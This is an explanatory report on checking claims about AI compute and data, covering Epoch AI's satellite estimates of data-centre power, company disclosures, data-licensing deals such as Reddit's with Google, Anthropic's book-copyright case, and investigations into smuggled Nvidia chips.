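Shared errors also make averaging much less useful. Suppose *n* estimates each have a typical error σ, and their errors have a correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Averaging four independent estimates would halve the error, but averaging four whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by only 8%.

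Epoch AI relies on the research that analysts make public, and it warns that its work is no substitute for the proprietary research they sell. Those analysts may have better data, for example from contacts at factories and server makers, but they seldom publish the models behind their numbers. Forecasters who can't afford a subscription have to take the numbers on trust, and even subscribers may be unable to test them.

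Company disclosures are a better check because they don't come from the analysts. Epoch used a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus later listed its compute spending as $7.3 billion, about 7% more. The difference is well within the 20% error that Epoch had allowed.

Epoch checked its estimate of CoreWeave's chips against the company's revenue. CoreWeave reported that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024, and that its power capacity grew from 360 to 850 megawatts during 2025. Epoch used its estimate of Nvidia's sales mix to convert the extra power into a number of chips. It then assumed that CoreWeave rented out Hoppers at $2 an hour and Blackwells at $3, with 80% of the chips in use. That would have earned CoreWeave about $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The match supports the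 estimate but doesn't prove it, because rents 10% higher and a fleet about 10% smaller would have produced almost the same revenue.

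## Can building sites and power supplies confirm that compute was delivered?

Chip makers' revenue shows roughly how many chips they sold, but not where the chips went or whether anyone has plugged them in. A large cluster needs a building, a power supply and a lot of cooling, and outsiders can photograph all three even though they can't see the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group turns this evidence into estimates for individual data centres.

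### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, which often give only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the area until it found a large patch of newly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site in Indiana that Epoch AI already knew.

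An AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has rows of cooling fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished, but too coarse to show the equipment. To count fans, researchers buy commercial images, ideally with pixels 30 centimetres wide or less.

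The chips may not be running yet when a building's roof is finished. Epoch AI allows 150 days after that for workers to install the racks and network, and longer if no cooling or power equipment has appeared by then.

### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling at a site limits how many chips can run there. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on features that are visible from above, such as its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

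*IT power* = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the servers and the network connecting them. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. From this, the model predicts 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which standard industry conversions turn into 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the prediction.

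The next formula converts power into chips:

*chips* = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch multiplies the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. At that factor, a chip that draws 700 watts would need about 1,220 watts of IT power, so 100 megawatts would support about 82,000 chips. Epoch then converts this count into H100-equivalents.

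If a company has disclosed how many chips it has, Epoch uses that number to estimate power, instead of the reverse, and trusts the result more than an estimate based on counting fans.

Cooling and other building equipment also use electricity, so Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others to get the power of the whole facility. Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre in Memphis, therefore has about 830 megawatts of server power, 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.3 gigawatts of facility power, and a press release could use any of the three figures.

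Confusing facility power with IT power can make a finished site look unfinished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projected that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, would have 1.2 gigawatts of power and 1.0 million H100-equivalents when complete. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the campus at 824 megawatts, about a third less. But Epoch AI also credited it with 1.02 million H100-equivalents, so the campus had apparently reached its planned size. The 1.2 gigawatts must have been facility power, while the ranking uses IT power.

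### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 357 and 700 megawatts.

The cooling model alone could be further off. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be as much as twice the prediction or as little as half, depending on operating conditions such as fan speed. Epoch says it hasn't seen errors that large. In two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect, and in the others they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch had found bigger errors at first and tuned the model on the same reference data, so the comparison makes the model look more accurate than it is.

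The early months of Colossus 2 are a fairer test of estimates based on cooling equipment. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis reported that the site had about 200 megawatts of cooling within six months of the start of work. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the same figure for the 121 chillers in an image from September 2025. Eight months later, SpaceX reported in its registration statement that the first cluster there had 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch takes that to mean server power, which corresponds to about 239 megawatts of IT power. On that reading, the estimate from the chillers was 16% too low, well within the stated error.

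Misidentifying the type of cooling causes larger errors. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

Other researchers can repeat Epoch's calculations more easily than its image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

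### Permits, turbines and power companies

Air quality permits give a second estimate of a site's power. American data centres normally need one because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power, so adding up the generators can greatly underestimate the site's power. Permits also describe planned construction, which may be delayed or cancelled. Microsoft, for example, stopped work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

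The permit for Colossus 2's power supply covered different generators from the ones in use. The site gets its power from gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted about 59 of them in satellite images in May 2026, totalling roughly 1.3 gigawatts. Two months earlier, Mississippi's environmental regulator had approved 41 permanent generators totalling about 1.2 gigawatts. None of these had been installed. The turbines in the images were temporary units that, in the regulator's view, needed no such permit. The permit alone would have given almost the right capacity by coincidence, while adding it to the capacity seen in the images would have given 2.5 gigawatts, nearly twice what was there.

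Dividing the 1.3 gigawatts by 1.4 gives about 930 megawatts of IT power, if none of the turbines were spares. That is close to the 900 megawatts or so that Epoch calculated from the turbines in June.

Power companies' records helped at SpaceX's older Memphis site, Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* cites a disclosure by the electricity provider and images of the substations. In September 2025 the images showed that workers had removed some chillers, while a new substation still looked unconnected. Epoch cut its estimate of the site's working capacity from 340 to 268 megawatts, then restored the 340 figure in November, when the substation should have been supplying power. Counting the installed chips during those seven weeks would have overstated working capacity by about a quarter.

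### How much of the world's compute the data covers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information to compile a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, which it estimated were 10–20% of all that existed. It included systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one when they began operating. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, the paper found that companies owned 80% of such machines, up from 40% in 2019, with governments owning most of the rest. That split depends on which owners publicise their machines, because the dataset missed most AI supercomputers.

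Epoch AI's satellite work was smaller at its launch in November 2025, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch called this about 15%, though the rounded figures give 17%.

| Date | Sites or systems | Estimated share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
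| April 2025 | Over 500 | 10–20% |
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 96 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

The September figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest interval is wide partly because the world total comes from chip makers' sales figures, which have their own errors. The five largest sites now on the list all belong to companies.

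When Epoch's database launched, about 85% of the compute delivered was outside it. Jacobs's TechSpot article, *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, mistakenly said that the data centres Epoch could not find accounted for roughly 15%.

The mistake matters to anyone who looks for a data centre on the map and doesn't find it. By the formula for missing records, a reader who was 80% sure the site existed should drop to about 77% if the map covers 15% of compute, but to 38% if it covers 85%. Coverage by compute is only a rough guide here, because the map is much more likely to include a huge site than a small one. The map's threshold for American sites is about 100 megawatts at full size, and many smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of compute.

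### Musk's gigawatt

Satellite images are most useful for checking a company's claim that a named site has reached a certain size by a certain date. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale AI cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch's images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Even if Epoch's estimate was too low by a factor of two, its worst-case error, the whole facility would have drawn less than a gigawatt.

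Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 239 megawatts in mid-January, 490 in early April and 946 in mid-June. Musk's figure for January was therefore about four times too high, or about three times if he meant facility power. Facility power probably passed a gigawatt between April and June, three to five months after he announced it.

Epoch made the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. In November 2025 it forecast that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt of facility power in February, a date that was at least five weeks too early. Its measurements of current capacity are better evidence than its forecasts.

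### Does SpaceX have 1.7 gigawatts?

SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Epoch put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early September and gave the same figure in November, so SpaceX's figure looks 80% too high.

Part of the gap arises because SpaceX's figure covers the whole company. Colossus 1 adds 340 megawatts, and a small site in Atlanta adds about 17 megawatts, according to a map that Globaia made from Epoch's data. Together with the site already counted, they come to 1.3 gigawatts, which leaves 0.4 gigawatts unexplained.

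The companies may be measuring different things. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) called its figure "nameplate compute" without defining the term, which normally means the power that equipment is built to draw. If SpaceX meant facility power, Epoch's three sites would come to about 1.8 gigawatts, close to the 1.7. But their facility power was also about 1.8 gigawatts at the end of June, when SpaceX reported only 1.4. Their IT power at that date was 1.3 gigawatts, which is much closer to SpaceX's figure.

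The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that SpaceX added capacity over the summer that Epoch hasn't recorded yet. SpaceX's total rose by 0.3 gigawatts between June and September, while Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 stayed at its mid-June level. Epoch's figures have lagged behind the company's before. At the end of March, SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt, but Epoch's total for its three sites was about 0.6 until an image from 6 April raised it to 0.85.

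SpaceX also spent enough to have added that much. Its capital expenditure was $19.6 billion in the third quarter. If it spent about $2.5 billion of that on rockets and satellites, as it did in the second quarter, about $17 billion went to AI. That would pay for about 0.45 gigawatts of IT power at the typical cost Epoch gives, $38 billion per gigawatt. Some of the money may have bought equipment for later use, and the spending figures come from SpaceX's own accounts.

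The two figures don't conflict, but Epoch's doesn't confirm SpaceX's, partly because its 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 came from SpaceX. SpaceX's registration statement described clusters of 210, 220 and over 400 megawatts of compute power at the site, the last still planned. Their total of 830 megawatts, multiplied by 1.14 for networking, gives 946. Epoch then checked whether the site could support that much and found cooling for about 850 megawatts and turbines for about 900. This outside evidence supports at least 90% of the figure for that site, which is good agreement for a method with errors of up to 40%. It also shows that the planned expansion went ahead.

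SpaceX (2026) said on an August call with investors that it expected to end the year with over 2 gigawatts. Epoch projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.5 gigawatts only in February 2027, which would bring the three sites to 1.9 gigawatts. If SpaceX reports more than 2 gigawatts for December, new images should show either that Colossus 2 was built faster than projected or that there is another site.

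### Tenants, chips and idle machines

Images of a data centre can't show who is using it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, yet an image from mid-June showed no major changes since February. Epoch AI knew about the new tenant from Anthropic's announcement. Without an announcement, Epoch has to guess who the user is, and its *Google Omaha* marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

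The type of chip is usually a guess too. Epoch infers it from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Google site opened in early 2026 holds a mixture of two recent TPU versions. This guess can greatly change the compute estimate. The Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and about 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 has 9% less power and 36% more compute. A 500-megawatt site would hold 394,000 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 588,000 at the second, which is nearly 50% more, even if the power estimate is exact.

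Some data centres are hard to assess from the outside. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover them, though each can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch expects companies to use this design less as chips get hotter.

The hardest thing to see is whether the machines are working. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started up. Cooling equipment shows how much power the chips could draw, but Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Heat from a building looks the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so photographs can't confirm a forecaster's assumption that a whole site is being used for one training run.

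## Can purchases of data be checked?

Satellite images and customs records can't confirm a purchase of data, because no building goes up and the seller sends the files over the internet. The seller also keeps a copy and can sell the same files again, so spending on data is a poor guide to how much data developers have. If two developers license the same newspaper's archive, for example, the seller receives two payments for it.

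The sums are also small relative to the buyers' finances. In February 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit, a public discussion site, $60 million a year for content to train its AI models, as 404 Media's *Reddit* notes. That is about one five-thousandth of the 2023 revenue of Google's parent company, far too small to need its own line in the accounts. Anthropic spent $60 million on compute roughly every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. But Reddit's revenue was only $804 million in 2023, so the Google contract mattered to its investors. Data purchases are therefore more likely to appear in the seller's accounts than in the buyer's.

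Contracts often require both sides to keep the terms secret, and many sellers publish no accounts. Developers also pay people to write and grade example answers, usually through private companies that file nothing with the SEC.

### Reddit and Google, stage by stage

Reddit's sale to Google is a good test because the seller's filing, a press report and the buyer's statement all date from the same week. According to Fortune (2024), Reddit disclosed in its registration statement that in January 2024 it had made data licensing arrangements with a total contract value of $203 million, lasting two to three years. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of that as revenue in 2024. Google announced the partnership without giving a price.

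The $203 million covers all the January arrangements, so it doesn't show Google's share, but the reported $60 million a year is consistent with that total. If Google's contract began in late January, it would have brought in about $55 million in 2024, leaving about $11 million of that year's expected minimum to come from other buyers. Over three years, Google would pay $180 million and the others $23 million. The others' total would equal roughly two years of payments at their 2024 rate. A two-year Google contract fits less well, because the others would then owe $83 million and their payments would have to almost triple after 2024.

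The filing is also consistent with other prices. If Google paid $50 million a year for three years, for example, the other buyers would owe $53 million. The press figure is plausible, but the filing doesn't confirm it.

Later accounts show that Reddit delivered data to at least one customer. Its "other revenue", which is mostly data licensing, was $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 8% on a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Reddit hits $726M revenue as AI-powered ads drive 70% growth*. That implies about $33 million in the last quarter of 2024, half of the minimum for that whole year. By then Reddit had other new customers besides Google. It told investors in its *Q1 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2024) that it had signed more data licensing partners, and OpenAI announced a deal with Reddit in May 2024.

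| Stage | Best evidence | Verdict on "Google pays Reddit $60 million a year" |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Google's statement, without a price | Deal confirmed, price inconclusive |
| Contracted | $203 million for all the January arrangements | Inconclusive |
| Committed | At least $66.4 million of revenue expected in 2024 | Inconclusive |
| Delivered | About $33 million of other revenue in late 2024, from all buyers | Inconclusive |
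| Paid | No public record of Google's payments | Inconclusive |
| Used | Google's statement that it could train on the content | Inconclusive, as it names no model or amount |

Reddit's accounts show a total of $143.7 million in contracted revenue not yet earned at the end of 2025, mainly from long-term content licences. The January 2024 contracts could have left at most $136.6 million unearned after their first year, and less after their second, so Reddit must have signed or extended other long contracts. The $143.7 million is almost exactly four quarters of Reddit's "other revenue" at the latest rate, so Reddit will have to renew contracts to keep this income much beyond 2026.

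### What academic publishers report

Academic publishers have sold AI companies access to their books and journals. The publishers' accounts give totals for these sales but seldom name the buyers, and the totals vary widely from one period to the next. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) reported that Wiley, an American publisher whose financial year ends in April, earned $40 million from AI licensing in its 2025 financial year and $29 million in the next quarter.

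Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four would have given a forecast of $116 million for the year. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* reports $49 million, so the forecast would have been 2.4 times the actual figure. The other three quarters brought in only about $20 million combined. Some of the $49 million may not have come from AI developers, because Wiley also mentioned growing revenue from corporate customers.

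Sellers can also record revenue on a different date from the deal. Wiley recorded $9 million from one new licence in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year and expected to record another $9 million in the next period, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025*. A reader who saw $9 million in both years' accounts might count two purchases instead of one.

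The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* (2024) reported that Microsoft had paid Informa, the British owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, an initial £8 million for book data. A week later Informa said it expected £58 million from AI partnerships that year and had at least one other partner, which it did not identify. Using the initial fee as Informa's AI sales for the year would have understated them by a factor of about seven.

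Informa later stopped giving such a convenient figure, but a reader can still work out a minimum. In Informa's *2025 Half-Year Results* (2025), Taylor & Francis grew by 11.9%, or by 3–4% without data licences that it didn't expect to recur. Let *d* be data licence revenue in the first half of 2025 and *d*₀ the same revenue a year earlier, both as shares of the earlier year's other revenue. If other revenue grew by 3.5%, then

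1.035 + *d* = 1.119 × (1 + *d*₀)

Since *d*₀ can't be negative, *d* is at least 8.4%. The division must have sold at least £8.4 million of data licences in early 2025 for every £100 million it earned from its ordinary business in early 2024.

Informa told investors in its *2025 Half-Year Results Transcript* (2025) that the licences don't individually recur, though it was then in about its third year of signing them. It has since removed them from its headline growth measure. Growth for the whole group was just under 8% in early 2025 with the licences included, and 6.8% in Informa's *2026 Half Year Results* (2026) with them excluded, so the apparent slowdown might come entirely from the change in definition.

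### Deals that neither side has priced

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Neither company gave a price. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology.

The figure may well be right, but the seller owns the newspaper, so the report isn't independent confirmation. The words "could be worth" also suggest a maximum more than a commitment. As with cloud credits, a record of cash payments would leave out the part of the price that OpenAI pays in credits.

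### The books Anthropic bought and the books it copied

Lawsuits can reveal purchases that no seller would recognise as a sale of AI data. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for copying their books. In the court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the judge describes Anthropic's data in far more detail than the company had published.

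Anthropic first took books without paying. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. The company then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022.

The seven million copies clearly contained far fewer than seven million different books. The order lists 22 pirated copies of six books by the three authors, or almost four copies of each. This ratio probably doesn't apply to the whole collection, because authors who go to court may write more widely copied books than most.

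In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He emailed major publishers about licences but let the talks lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, often second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

The order gives the cost only as "many millions of dollars", so nobody can calculate a price per book from it. The sellers' accounts wouldn't have helped, because a distributor records a sale of used books the same way whether the buyer reads them or scans them. Publishers earn nothing from second-hand sales, so the purchases wouldn't appear in their accounts either. Anthropic had already pirated some of the books it bought, so adding the two collections together would count those books twice.

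The order is strong evidence of the downloads and purchases, which Anthropic did not dispute, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic used and how much the books mattered to its models. Engineers chose different subsets of the books for different models. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used for various models, then took it back in April 2025. The judge criticised the company for withholding information and held the gaps in the record against it. He was also ruling before trial, when judges must read disputed facts in favour of the side that did not ask for the ruling.

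The judge ruled that training on the books and scanning the bought ones were lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, notes that buying a legal copy later did not excuse the piracy.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion plus interest. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports from the company's S-1 that it paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that Anthropic paid $450 million on 19 August and owed another $450 million by September 2027, according to AllMind. The remaining $300 million matches an instalment due on the court's final approval, which came in July. Both sides have reported to an authority that can punish false statements, so the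 evidence is better than for any of the licensing deals.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers about half a million works at roughly $3,000 each. It ends claims over past copying but does not license future training, so counting it as a data purchase would overstate Anthropic's purchases by the full amount. Cape Fear Advisors found that HarperCollins is due to receive some of the money, but that its parent company's filing described the amount and timing as uncertain.

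Other owners say that Anthropic used their data without a licence. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, and a court has since narrowed the case to breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition. Anthropic denies wrongdoing. If Reddit is right, its licensing revenue includes no payment from one large user of its data.

### What developers must now publish

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. The EU's AI Act has required this since August 2025 for new general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must fill in a form written by the European Commission. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It lists the points a developer has to cover but doesn't prescribe a form.

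| | EU summary | California |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Not required | Not required |
| Seller | Not required for content licensed from its owners; other private datasets by name if they are publicly known | The sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Quantity | Broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Whether the developer bought anything | Whether it has licences from content owners, and for what type of content | Whether it bought or licensed the datasets |

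The EU form's ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The top range covers everything above that, so a developer could double its purchases of text without ticking a different box.

The most useful answer for a checker would be that the developer has no licences from content owners. If a publisher's accounts named that developer as a paying customer, either the answer or the accounts would probably be wrong. The EU form also requires large developers to list the websites that supplied most of their scraped text. A publisher on that list may have had its articles scraped for free before it sold any.

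The easiest summaries to check are those for models whose developers relied on public data. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published an EU summary for its small model SmolLM3, and the Swiss universities that developed the model Apertus also published one. Anyone can download most of the datasets and count the text, but there are few purchases to confirm.

The safety report that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in May 2025 is closer to what a commercial developer discloses about its data. It lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who agreed and data that Anthropic generated itself. The list confirms that Anthropic paid for some data but gives no seller, price or amount. A reader could not have learned from it about the scanned second-hand books, which became widely known through the court order a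 month later.

### When the buyer is a government

Governments also buy data, including phone location records, from brokers that collect it from apps and other companies. In a January 2022 report that the US government released in June 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence recommended that intelligence agencies catalogue their data purchases as far as they could. This implies that even officials with security clearances had no complete list.

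The panel found some purchases in contract notices on SAM.gov, including an FBI contract with ZeroFox for social media alerts and a Coast Guard contract with Babel Street for collecting and translating public information. It did not publish a total. These notices are easier to find than most AI contracts because the brokers sell little besides data, so searching for the company's name is enough.

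A search of public records helped The Wall Street Journal report in 2020 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought $190,000 of licences from Venntel, a company that sells phone location data. The contract showed the price and the seller, but not how much data the agency received or whether anyone looked at it.

Information requests have filled some of the gaps in public records. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the Department of Homeland Security for its records and in July 2022 published thousands of pages on the department's dealings with Venntel and Babel Street. The records included about 336,000 location points, about 113,000 of them from one part of the south-western United States over three days in 2018. This proves that the department received the data. The department released only part of the raw data, so 336,000 points is a minimum.

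Agencies have confirmed some purchases under pressure from Congress. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden released a letter in which the director of the National Security Agency confirmed that it buys records of internet connections within the United States. The letter gave no seller or price. Agencies buy such records mainly to search them, and none of these documents shows whether anyone has trained an AI model on the records.

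## Which methods work where records are scarce?

Many reported purchases leave only one document, a company name or nothing at all. Comparing a buyer's accounts with a supplier's is impossible if neither publishes any. Atkinson and O'Bryan's search for AI-written text can show that officials use AI, but not that anyone bought it. Other methods need fewer records, and journalists and researchers have tried most of them on the trade in restricted Nvidia chips, where buyers and sellers have strong reasons to keep quiet.

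### Checking a single document

A researcher should first check where a document came from, because a screenshot on social media is much easier to fake than a notice on a university's website. The next step is to find the original page and look for a dated copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If there isn't one, anyone can ask the archive to save the page. An archived copy proves that the page existed on that date, but its contents could still be false.

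Contract numbers can also expose a fake. Burgiss lists two Tsinghua University purchases of Nvidia cards, number 20240391 from 17 June 2024 and number 20240597 from 17 July. The numbers begin with the year and rise with the date, as they should if the university numbers its projects in order. An August notice numbered 20240100 would need explaining, though the project might have been slow.

The researcher then checks the company registry to see whether the supplier existed on the award date and plausibly sells computers.

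The last check is the price. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology for about $123,000, or $61,500 per chip, according to Attack of the Fanboy's account of a Reuters report. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese businessman shows off sanctions-busting NVIDIA AI GPUs he bought* gives a European price of $273,000 for a board with eight H200s in December 2024, or about $34,000 per chip before tax. The university's price was 1.8 times as high, or 1.6 times if it included China's 13% value added tax. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices for smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the notice looks like a real purchase on the grey market. A price of $20,000 per chip would have suggested a different chip or a fake. The comparison is rough, because the European price is almost two years older and is for chips on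 a shared board.

The price check fails when a contract bundles many products. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reports in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often inside large orders from several manufacturers. C4ADS published four examples, but only one, a state-owned institute's order for four A100s, is an award that names a restricted AI chip. Checking the other 52 chips requires the underlying records, which C4ADS provides on request.

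### Company registries and site visits

A registry search can show who controls an unfamiliar buyer or seller. The researcher notes the company's founding date, address and owners, then searches for the same owners, executives and patents at other companies. A visit to the address shows whether anyone works there.

The New York Times checked the registered addresses of Chinese firms that the US government had cleared to buy or handle H200s, in a report carried by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). One of them, New Matrix, was about 17 months old and had clearance to assemble H200s into servers. When it was cleared, its registered address was a compound where thousands of other firms are also registered on paper. It later moved its registration to an industrial park, where the New York Times found an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling. The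 building's directory did not list the firm, and the property managers had no record of it.

Corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the US trade blacklist. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. Maginfra, another cleared company, also had a deserted office, and it shares staff and patents with Inspur, a blacklisted server maker.

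These checks are good evidence that New Matrix does not operate from its listed address, but it could have staff elsewhere. Shared owners are weaker evidence of who controls the company. None of this shows whether New Matrix received any chips. Establishing that would take a delivery record.

A registry search can also catch a buyer whose line of business doesn't fit the purchase. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in Florida allege two men set up a fake property company in Tampa to ship Nvidia chips to China, and that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. A property company ordering hundreds of data-centre chips should have raised questions. But a smuggler can just as easily register a company with "technology" in its name.

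Visits to data centres can fail too. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, people accused of diverting Super Micro servers to China used a hair dryer to move labels from real machines to dummies for inspectors to find. An inspector who counts servers without switching them on can wrongly confirm a delivery.

### Customs and shipping records

Commercial firms sell shipment records from some countries, including Vietnam and India. Researchers search these records for chip models or the names of companies they already suspect, then look for goods that enter a country and soon leave again. They can also compare one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports.

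C4ADS used the first method in an investigation published on 9 September (C4ADS, 2026). It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million.

The Tom's Hardware headline *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives a very different impression of the same investigation. The shipments and the 56 university chips add up to only $15.1 million. The billions come from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS took that figure from Bloomberg and The New York Times and added research on who owns Megaspeed. The $4.6 billion covers everything the company imported, including chips still in its data centres. Someone who read only the headline could overestimate what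 C4ADS traced by a factor of about 300.

The $13.4 million total also has weaknesses. Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong company, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If the total includes that trade, 65% of it came from one day. Some records had no weight or freight cost, or had suspiciously round values. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so chips can pass through legitimately, although that would not explain why they then went to Hong Kong.

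A second investigation supports part of the pattern. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. Two of the shipments, containing 24 A100s in total, went from a Vietnamese company to ELB International in Hong Kong, one of the two main importers in the C4ADS data. But both groups used trade data and may have found the same records.

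Comparing the totals two countries report can reveal trade on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese law didn't forbid these imports, so importers had less reason to lie than exporters did. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

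Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they are going. If a server made in Malaysia goes to China through Singapore, Malaysia may count it as an export to Singapore and China may count it as an import from Malaysia. The totals also don't show which chips the servers contained.

Customs records are least reliable when the exporter lies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with AI chips worth over $12 million, which the shipper had declared as ordinary electronic goods. Searching customs records for servers or Nvidia models would have missed them. Customs data also miss chips that stay in one country and serve foreign customers over the internet. Chinese technology companies lease about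 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Researchers have tried to estimate the total number of smuggled AI chips from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. Later estimates are higher, partly because they cover longer periods.

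| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
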